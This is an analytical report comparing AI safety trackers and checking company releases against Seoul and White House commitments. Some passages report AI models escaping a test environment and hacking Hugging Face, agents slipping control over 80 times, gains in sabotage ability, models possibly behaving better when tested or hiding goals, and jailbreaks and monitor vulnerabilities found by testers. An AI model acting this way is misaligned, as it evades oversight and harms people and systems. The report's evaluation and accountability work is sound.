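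Five of the nine companies responded in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI did not. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that it had contacted Mistral AI "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral AI told AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing models.

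The Winter 2025 edition also had responses from five companies, but out of eight. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of that edition, presented the participation of five leading companies as a first and a win for transparency. The five were probably Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. The 2026 report cites xAI's earlier answers, and the answers from Google DeepMind and Z.ai about the previous year imply that they had taken part too. If so, Meta replaced xAI in 2026, which kept the total at five. The Future of Life Institute adds that xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

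The survey has produced some information that is hard to get otherwise. OpenAI disclosed that many of its own teams had begun using the model before outsiders finished their safety tests. It also acknowledged that it had no written policy of notifying an outside authority if a model exceeded the risk level at which its own framework forbids release. The panel's recommendations to OpenAI cover both points. These admissions are more credible than a company's claims to have implemented its framework, because OpenAI had nothing to gain by inventing them.

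### Limits of the panel's judgement

The institute is open about many of the index's weaknesses. The institute relies mainly on public information, so it can't always tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about them. It can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also lacks good evidence on some of the most important practices, such as how much a company spends to protect its models' weights, and it may undervalue safety culture because this is hard to document.

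The panel has other limitations. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. Two reviewers can agree on all the facts and still give different grades. But experts can also mark a company down if they notice that its impressive policy has no effect, which a fixed rubric can't do unless someone thought to include a criterion for it.

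Readers can't tell how often this happens because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of 2.0 (a C) could mean that four reviewers each gave a C, or that two gave an A and two gave an F, in which case no reviewer thought the company deserved a C. The institute also doesn't state how many people graded each domain, so readers can't estimate how much one unusually harsh or generous reviewer affected the score.

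Confidentiality also makes it difficult to compare editions. Without the individual grades, readers can't remove Trager's from the July results to see whether the six returning reviewers had changed their minds about a company. They therefore can't tell whether a different grade reflects a change in the panel or in the company's behaviour.

The written comments help a little. They show, for example, that reviewers disagreed about the governance of companies with almost no public record. Some found too little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. But the comments are also anonymous, and readers can't match them to grades or tell whether one person wrote several.

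One good reason for some secrecy is that reviewers who might need a company's cooperation in their own research can be more candid if the company doesn't know who gave it a failing grade. But the institute could protect them and still publish the number of reviewers and the highest and lowest grade for each domain. Readers could then tell whether a difference such as the one between OpenAI's 2.31 and 2.28 matters.

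## Checking releases against the pledges

When a company releases a model, outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did for that release. This can reveal lapses that framework scores miss, since a framework's score stays the same even if the company ignores the framework. It also shows how a company interprets its own wording when following it strictly would be slow or expensive.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

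Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led standard tests "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) listed three earlier promises that seemed to require one in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. That October, it promised public reports on capabilities and limitations under a G7 code of conduct, and it did so again at Seoul.

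The dates below come from that article, a report in TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model without a safety report |
| 2 April | Google says it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product says there is no report because the release is "experimental" |
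| 16 April | Google publishes a model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations |
| Late June | A longer technical report appears |
| 29 August | Sixty UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking the Seoul commitments |

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the April card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

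The parliamentarians made their accusation in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the activist group PauseAI UK organised and addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. The letter now has 63 signatories, from both houses at Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and cited paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders help assess a model's risks. They asked Google to define deployment, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say who tested each model and when.

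Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said the institute received the model only after its release.

Nobody seems to dispute these dates. It is less clear than the letter implies that the late card broke the Seoul pledge, because the pledge calls for public reports but sets no deadline. On a literal reading, a card published three weeks late still counts. Google's critics can reasonably answer that a safety report is much less useful once people are using the model.

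The letter is also a little unfair to Google. It says that only a "minimal" card had appeared a month after the release, and doesn't mention the 17-page document or the June report.

Google's failure to say who tested the model is harder to defend. The April document referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them or saying whether a government was among them, and Google did not answer journalists' questions about this at the time. Google could have complied with paragraph VIII in a sentence or two. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold some sensitive information, but Google did not give that reason to the press, and it named the testers in August.

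### What counts as deployment, and as frontier AI

Google explained in April that it releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and publishes a model card when the finished product launches. Days before giving this explanation, according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The approach would make more sense for a trial with a few hundred users.

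The Seoul text doesn't define deployment. The parliamentarians argued that a model "has been deployed in every meaningful sense" when anyone on the internet can use it. Their reading fits the purpose of the commitments better, since a public model can help someone plan a cyberattack whatever the company calls the release. Google's reading also means that a model that remains experimental never needs a card, because a card is due only when the finished product launches. According to a footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "was released as an experimental model only".

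OpenAI relied on a different definition in 2025, when it announced it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. This is a stronger defence than Google's, since the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. However, a model that is second best overall can still be the best at something dangerous, and if the company tests it privately, the public has to trust that the company has ruled this out.

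Even a company that agrees it must publish a report can put very little in it. Meta released a card for its Llama 4 model, but Nolan found it about as brief and limited as Google's first one. The Seoul text doesn't set a minimum length or list the results a report must contain, so critics could call the card inadequate but would have struggled to prove that it broke the pledge.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 29 August, TIME reported that the company had yet to publish any safety report for it. If so, xAI was at least four weeks late, compared with about three for Google's first card, and critics had no document to examine at all.

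xAI could answer that any promise in its framework to share evaluation results was still only a draft. It had no such excuse under the Seoul commitments, which include public reporting on models' capabilities and limitations. TIME did not include a reply from xAI.

The accusation rests on one sentence in an article about Google. A journalist can easily miss a document that a company posts without announcing it, so anyone relying on this case should check the date of any Grok 4 model card on xAI's website. A card from late August would still be weeks late but would make the case much more like Google's.

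### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and published its system card the same day. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level in case a model deceives its developers or sabotages their research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

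This complaint concerned a legal duty as well as a voluntary pledge, because California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) had made large developers' frameworks binding since January. The law also requires these developers to publish a safety report for each new frontier model by the time it is released, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Google's three-week delay would therefore probably be illegal today if Gemini 2.5 Pro met the law's definition of a frontier model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. It adds that the Attorney General can sue over noncompliance but private parties cannot, so The Midas Project could only make its case in public.

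OpenAI replied that the extra protections are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and conceded that readers could think the protections applied regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

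Two other admissions in the system card support the critics. OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. It therefore couldn't easily argue that it had met the stricter reading anyway. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

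OpenAI was also much more cautious about its uncertainty over the model's cybersecurity capability than over its autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it went ahead because it had no evidence that the model was capable enough, although it lacked a good way to find out. The system card reports "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the cyber tests, and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. These results may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but they are a reason to doubt that the model lacked it.

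In OpenAI's favour, Apollo Research found that the model rarely deceived people covertly. But Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotage than any it had tested before, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework is legally unclear. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause before the release, since the law allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

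### After the Hugging Face breach

The argument resumed in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports that Johnston said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. That is a fair question about the July models, but the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability in February.

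Critics also asked whether OpenAI should have stopped development. Its framework promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. By Nolan's account, a model can reach that level for cybersecurity in two ways:

- It finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended systems without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

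Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at the Critical level, but acknowledged the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. That objection applies only to the first route to that level. Under the second, people would have to agree on whether Hugging Face was well defended, whether the strategy was new and how much guidance the models had received. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

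The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and test environments. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach.

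California's claims against OpenAI are allegations and concern testing more than any release, but they show how much a tracker can miss. According to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state served the company with a subpoena in September. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody could have learned this by comparing a framework with a model card. The state says that even with the subpoena, most of what it received was already public or heavily redacted.

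### A promise kept at some cost

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is also the clearest case here of a company keeping a promise that meant limiting access to its own product. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse for models at the High level. The company was not certain that the model had reached this level and could have argued that the safeguards were unnecessary, but it applied them anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and introduced vetting for people who wanted to use it for risky security work.

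These measures inconvenienced paying customers. OpenAI also built a monitor to catch dangerous requests and answers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the answers it flagged were harmful or high-risk. OpenAI chose to accept the false alarms because it preferred to block some harmless work rather than miss an attack.

Customers could see the restrictions, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's word. That doesn't mean the safeguards were good enough. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in only about ten hours of manual work, and it succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still released the model, reasoning that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it could detect and ban the people who used them.

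Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but this is a less clear example because the company had narrowed its security standard eight days earlier. Its six-week training delay in late 2026 may have cost more than anything OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a delay shows that a company kept a promise only if it had promised to delay, and otherwise it is evidence of caution.

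### Why the cases don't give a compliance rate

These cases don't show how often companies keep their promises, because journalists and campaigners mostly report failures. TIME mentioned that OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day it released the model, but only to contrast it with Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025 without one.

OpenAI published the Deep Research report 22 days late, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card, but the parliamentarians wrote to Google. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said his group was worried about other companies too and had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That is a good reason for a British group to choose a target, but it means the number of complaints against a company is weak evidence of how it compares with others. A company that publishes more also gives its critics more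 material to challenge. The Midas Project could contest OpenAI's reading of its framework partly because OpenAI had explained that reading in the system card.

Calculating a proper compliance rate would require a list of every release by every signatory, including the uneventful ones, and agreement on which promises applied to each. Suppose a company releases ten models. Eight have a safety report on the first day, the ninth gets one three weeks later, and the tenth never gets one because the company says it isn't a frontier model. If all ten models count and reports must be prompt, the company has kept its promise 80% of the time. If the tenth doesn't count, the figure is 89%, and if late reports are also acceptable, it is 100%.

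Even an agreed figure would cover only the promises that companies must keep when they release a model. Companies also make promises about training, security and their own staff's use of models, and most of these have no public date on which anyone could check them.

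## How reliance on company disclosure shapes the grades

Trackers get most of their information about training, security and internal model use from the companies themselves. A grade based on these disclosures therefore reflects both how well a company behaves and how much it publishes, and readers can't easily separate the two.

### Grades that are too high or too low

The table shows what happens when a tracker grades a company from its documents alone.

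| | Full documents | Sparse documents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong practice | High grade, about right | Low grade, too low |
| Weak practice | High grade, too high, if the documents mostly contain promises | Low grade, about right |

A company with weak safety practices may write openly about its failings, and a careful grader will then mark it down. But safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, which take little effort to write.

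SaferAI acknowledges in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that its scores may underrate companies with "strong internal practices and sparse documentation" and overrate those that make detailed commitments and then don't follow through. It adds that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits. SaferAI argues that a low score is still a fair criticism of the framework, because the criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. That is reasonable, as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of how dangerous the company is.

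In its first round of ratings, SaferAI also gave credit for model cards and research papers. It stopped partly because companies publish very different amounts, so counting this material could favour larger companies. The change made the comparison fairer, but the scores now leave out some of the best public evidence of conduct. They also depend heavily on how well a company writes its framework. G42's framework came third of the twelve that SaferAI scored, with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped to write it. This doesn't show that the score is wrong, but good drafting advice can raise a company's grade before its practices change.

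SaferAI gives xAI as its example of an overrated company, because the model card for Grok 4 is missing. According to a footnote, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version removed, which Gallagher's account of the revision doesn't mention. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, the footnote adds. SaferAI's source is AI Lab Watch, so anyone relying on the claim should check it against the draft and final frameworks. If it is correct, SaferAI gave its score of 16% to a framework from which xAI had removed thresholds that its own model had exceeded.

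Even the company with the highest-scoring framework can have a serious lapse that the framework doesn't reveal. Anthropic came first with 34%, and in May 2025 it began filtering requests to its models for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models to help train them. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

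No one could have found this gap by reading the framework. The figures come from Anthropic's own risk report, so the company damaged its reputation by disclosing them. A competitor that found a similar gap and didn't disclose it would have kept its grade.

Underrated companies are harder to identify, because they haven't published the evidence in their favour. Mistral AI might be one, or it might do very little to meet its commitments.

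### Sixteen companies and the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of scoring from public disclosure, but it covers an earlier pledge than the Seoul commitments. It scored the sixteen companies that signed the eight White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. Ten of those companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and the two texts overlap on red-teaming, security and public reporting. The study does not score safety frameworks as such.

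The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none. They used only what companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The researchers considered this fairer because it let each company control its own score.

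Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scores required a good deal of judgement even with yes-or-no questions. The team published a reason for each decision, so readers can challenge any of them.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
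|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may well behave better, but they are also among the companies most likely to have staff who write long safety documents, which could raise their scores too.

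Some scores show how much the grades depend on what companies disclose. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming, because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, risks to society or national security. Only Google and Inflection AI got a point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't, because neither had published evidence that satisfied the researchers.

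The rubric can also produce generous scores. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The very high average for watermarks is partly due to companies such as Anthropic, which got all four points because it doesn't make audio or image models.

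Public reporting is the one commitment that researchers can grade directly from company disclosures, because publishing is what the companies promised to do. Anthropic got 100% and Apple 14%. OpenAI got 71%, losing points for not fully reporting its model's limitations or describing appropriate uses. Elsewhere, OpenAI's score of 83% means that the researchers found its documents convincing on 25 points out of 30, not that it kept 83% of its promises.

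The published averages differ slightly between versions. The main text gives an overall average of 53.3%, which the abstract of the fuller version rounds to 53%. The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%, which looks like a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft. A chart in the fuller version shows an average of 49% because it weights the eight commitments equally instead of the 30 indicators. These differences don't affect who came first or last.

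### Whether a low security score means poor security

The average for securing model weights is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. The difference is almost certainly due to Palantir, a data analysis company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, and Amazon and Google each got one. If the other eleven companies, including Palantir, got none, the average would be 16.7%. But the detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, which raises the average to 22.9%. It would be better to leave Palantir out, since it has no weights to protect. The average for the remaining fifteen companies is about 18%.

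Whichever figure is right, it doesn't show that the companies' security is poor, because they promised to protect their weights but not to publish how. A detailed description of the defences could help a thief, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complete transparency could undermine security. The commitment also covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it matters less for a company like Meta, which has published the weights of its main models.

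Secrecy is a poor excuse for some of the zeros, though. The indicators cover whether a company keeps its weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats. A company can confirm all three without telling an attacker anything useful. At least one company met each indicator, which suggests that the others could publish more with little risk.

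The zeros are therefore good evidence that many companies published too little about security, but weak evidence about how secure those companies were. High scores are also weak evidence of actual security. Anthropic was the only model developer to get the point for an insider programme, but five months after the study's cut-off it narrowed its security standard to exclude many of its own employees. Outsiders noticed this change only because Anthropic publishes the standard.

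### How Stanford's index treats silence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure, so a low score is fair even for a company that has good practices but keeps them secret. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company to submit a report on its practices, and seven did. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral AI and xAI), the team gathered the evidence itself, with help from AI agents, and checked the agents' findings by hand. The team then invited companies to clarify their practices and disclose more.

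For each of the 100 indicators, a company's file lists the disclosure, its source, the score and the reason for the score. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can keep it out. It gives zero for the size of the training data, which Anthropic calls proprietary. Refusing to disclose usually scores the same as saying nothing, but a company can get the point for payments to the owners of licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Anthropic didn't submit a report, but part of its file refers to "our help center", so it probably supplied some of the text later.

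The transparency index scores companies more on what they disclose than on how they behave. One indicator covers how companies pay and protect the people who produce their training data, and a company can earn the point by admitting that it doesn't know. That rule suits an index of transparency but would not make sense in one meant to measure responsible behaviour.

Companies that submitted reports scored considerably higher. The top three, including IBM, all submitted reports, while the bottom three (Mistral AI, Midjourney and xAI) did not. Writing a report may have helped, since a company knows where to find its own documents and can publish new information as it writes. But companies that are already open are also more likely to submit one. Anthropic is the clearest exception. Unlike OpenAI, it did not submit a report, but it disclosed enough to earn a point on nearly every indicator where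 OpenAI earned one, and on some others.

The way a tracker collects evidence can change the trend in scores as well as the ranking. The average score was 37 in 2023, when the team used only information that was already public. It rose to 58 in 2024, when companies wrote their own reports, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to this change. It fell to about 41 in 2025, but that edition also had new indicators and different companies. Wan and colleagues did find cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had previously disclosed, and these are better evidence of a decline than the averages.

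### What reviewers see from the inside

Reviewers with inside access can check some of what a company leaves out. METR, for example, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

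METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. Opus 4.6 might have noticed when it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Anthropic's main evidence about how much the model could do alone was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR was also unsure whether the model was really unable to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

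The private answers sometimes helped Anthropic's case. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but that staff had checked those tasks by hand and found them no more worrying than the rest, so METR reduced the severity of its objection. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Readers of Anthropic's public report would not have known about the scan failures or the problems with the test.

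METR also checked the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It thought all five removals were reasonable, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm. Anthropic labelled four of the removals as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained only commercially sensitive material, not intellectual property. Outsiders can't make such checks and have to guess why a passage is missing. However, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published everything it had shared only in private answers.

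The companies largely controlled METR's access, since METR can't compel them to hand over anything. For its review of another Anthropic report, from February 2026, METR (2026) assessed only the section on automated research. METR (2025) reports that in an earlier pilot it also interviewed key employees, and that both Anthropic's report and the review were revised several times during the process. Such exchanges can correct mistakes on both sides, but a reader who sees only the final review can't tell how serious the original problems were. METR handled this better in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised sabotage reports. It recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026).

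In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted broader terms for a pilot study. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* records that the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control. METR also stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

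METR's evidence is much stronger than a framework or a survey answer, but harder for anyone else to check. Readers can look up every quotation behind a SaferAI score, but they have to trust METR about evidence that a company kept confidential. METR also needs the companies' cooperation for its next study, and it advises companies on writing safety policies. Neither fact shows that it has been lenient, and its criticisms of Anthropic are fairly blunt.

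METR's reviews also differ from the trackers' grades because they assessed whether the companies' models were dangerous, not whether the companies had kept their Seoul commitments. The findings can still be relevant to the commitments, for example when METR judges a risk assessment inadequate.

The reviews also did not delay releases. METR published its assessment of Opus 4.6 weeks after the model went on public sale, and said it would have been less confident without those uneventful weeks of public use. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not used it. According to its list of publications, METR reviewed two sections anyway, in October and November. By then the report was well out of date, since it covered events only up to mid-July.

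### How far audits would replace self-disclosure

The laws discussed in SaferAI's study mostly make self-disclosure compulsory. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer's published framework must also cover models used only inside the company. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. These rules should lead to fewer companies with sparse documents, and the threat of a fine may discourage companies from making promises they don't intend to keep. But officials who read these frameworks still have to rely on the company's own account, much as SaferAI does.

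Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, on what they did to fulfil it. This would cost less than an audit. They praise Anthropic's web page listing its voluntary commitments and what it has done on each. If every signatory had a page like this, trackers would spend less time searching and could more easily notice a missing entry. But these pages would do little to expose a company that described its actions inaccurately.

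An audit, whether mandatory or voluntary, would replace self-disclosure only if the auditor could choose what to inspect, test it directly and publish a bad result. California says it learned little from its subpoena to OpenAI, so legal powers alone may not be enough.

Some of METR's work has tested whether safeguards work, which no framework can show. This comes close to the testing an audit would need. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later did the same at OpenAI.

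The scope of an outside test matters as much as the tester's access. When METR published its findings about Anthropic's monitoring on 26 March 2026, the filters on the contractor platforms were still off. METR was testing different systems, so it could not be expected to notice.

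## Where the ratings disagree, and why

Two trackers can reach opposite conclusions about a company without either making a mistake. IBM has the highest score ever on Stanford's transparency index, yet METR doesn't accept that IBM has published a safety framework. SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch rate Meta well below it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored the text of each framework. The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) and the July grades from its Summer 2026 edition. The AI Lab Watch scores come from Stein-Perlman (2025) and cover two of his categories, sharing information about risks and planning for dangerous capabilities. Stanford's scores measure disclosure. A dash in the table means the tracker did not score the company.

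| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (risk information / planning) | Stanford, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 | 35% / 14% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 | 32% / 0% | Middle group |
| G42 | 24% | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 | 0% / 0% | Middle group |
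| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 | 13% / 26% | Middle group |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – | 0% / 1% | – |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 | 28% / 0% | 14 |
| IBM | – | – | – | – | 95 |

These trackers did not all judge the same documents. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and finished before version 3.0 came out in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 2026, so its July grades reflect the rewritten policy. The institute also notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after the study in the table. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored one model per company, including Claude 4 for Anthropic and Grok 3 for xAI.

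### IBM's 95 out of 100

Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 points for what it discloses about Granite 3.3, a model it offers to businesses. IBM wrote its own transparency report for the index. IBM also favours open models, and Stanford CRFM found that developers who release their models' weights score higher than those who don't.

IBM responded to the Seoul pledge three days before the deadline with a post, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025). The company claims that its governance framework "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The post lists ethics principles, partnerships, open-source tools and a guide to using Granite responsibly. It doesn't name a level of risk at which IBM would act, or any circumstances in which it would stop developing or releasing a model. This is why METR left the company off its list. IBM probably failed The Midas Project's tracker for the same reason,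 although the tracker's announcement doesn't name it.

The two results are compatible because Stanford measures how much a company tells the public about a model, while the Seoul pledge covers what the company will do if a model becomes too dangerous. IBM can describe its training data in great detail without saying what it would do about a dangerous model. It might argue that Granite isn't a frontier model and so isn't covered by the pledge, but a high transparency score doesn't support that argument.

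xAI is nearly the reverse case. It has a published framework, and SaferAI gave it 31% for modelling how harm might occur, second only to Meta, because it includes concrete scenarios. But it got only 14 points from Stanford, and Stanford HAI reports that xAI shares no information about the risks of its models. This is hard to reconcile with the framework, or with the 28% that xAI got from AI Lab Watch for sharing risk information, more than twice Google DeepMind's score. The likeliest explanation is that Stanford was looking for information about Grok 3 in particular, which a general policy may not contain.

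Two trackers that value openness may still value different disclosures. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should share information about incidents, risks and capabilities but keep some capabilities research private. A company that explained exactly how it trained a powerful model could therefore gain points at Stanford and lose them at AI Lab Watch.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

According to SaferAI's study, AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, while SaferAI puts Meta ahead by a point. SaferAI explains that it scores only explicit commitments in the frameworks. The other two trackers also consider safety research and model cards. Meta describes its threat modelling and its monitoring of released models in more detail than Google DeepMind does. Google DeepMind more often leaves itself a choice, for example by writing that something "may be updated if deemed necessary",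 and SaferAI's rubric gives less credit for "may" than for "will".

The Future of Life Institute's grades support this explanation. In July 2026, Google DeepMind beat Meta in all six domains, but the gap was smallest for safety frameworks, where Google DeepMind got a C against Meta's C-. For information sharing, Google DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+. The two trackers therefore nearly agree about the frameworks, and most of Google DeepMind's overall lead comes from things SaferAI doesn't score.

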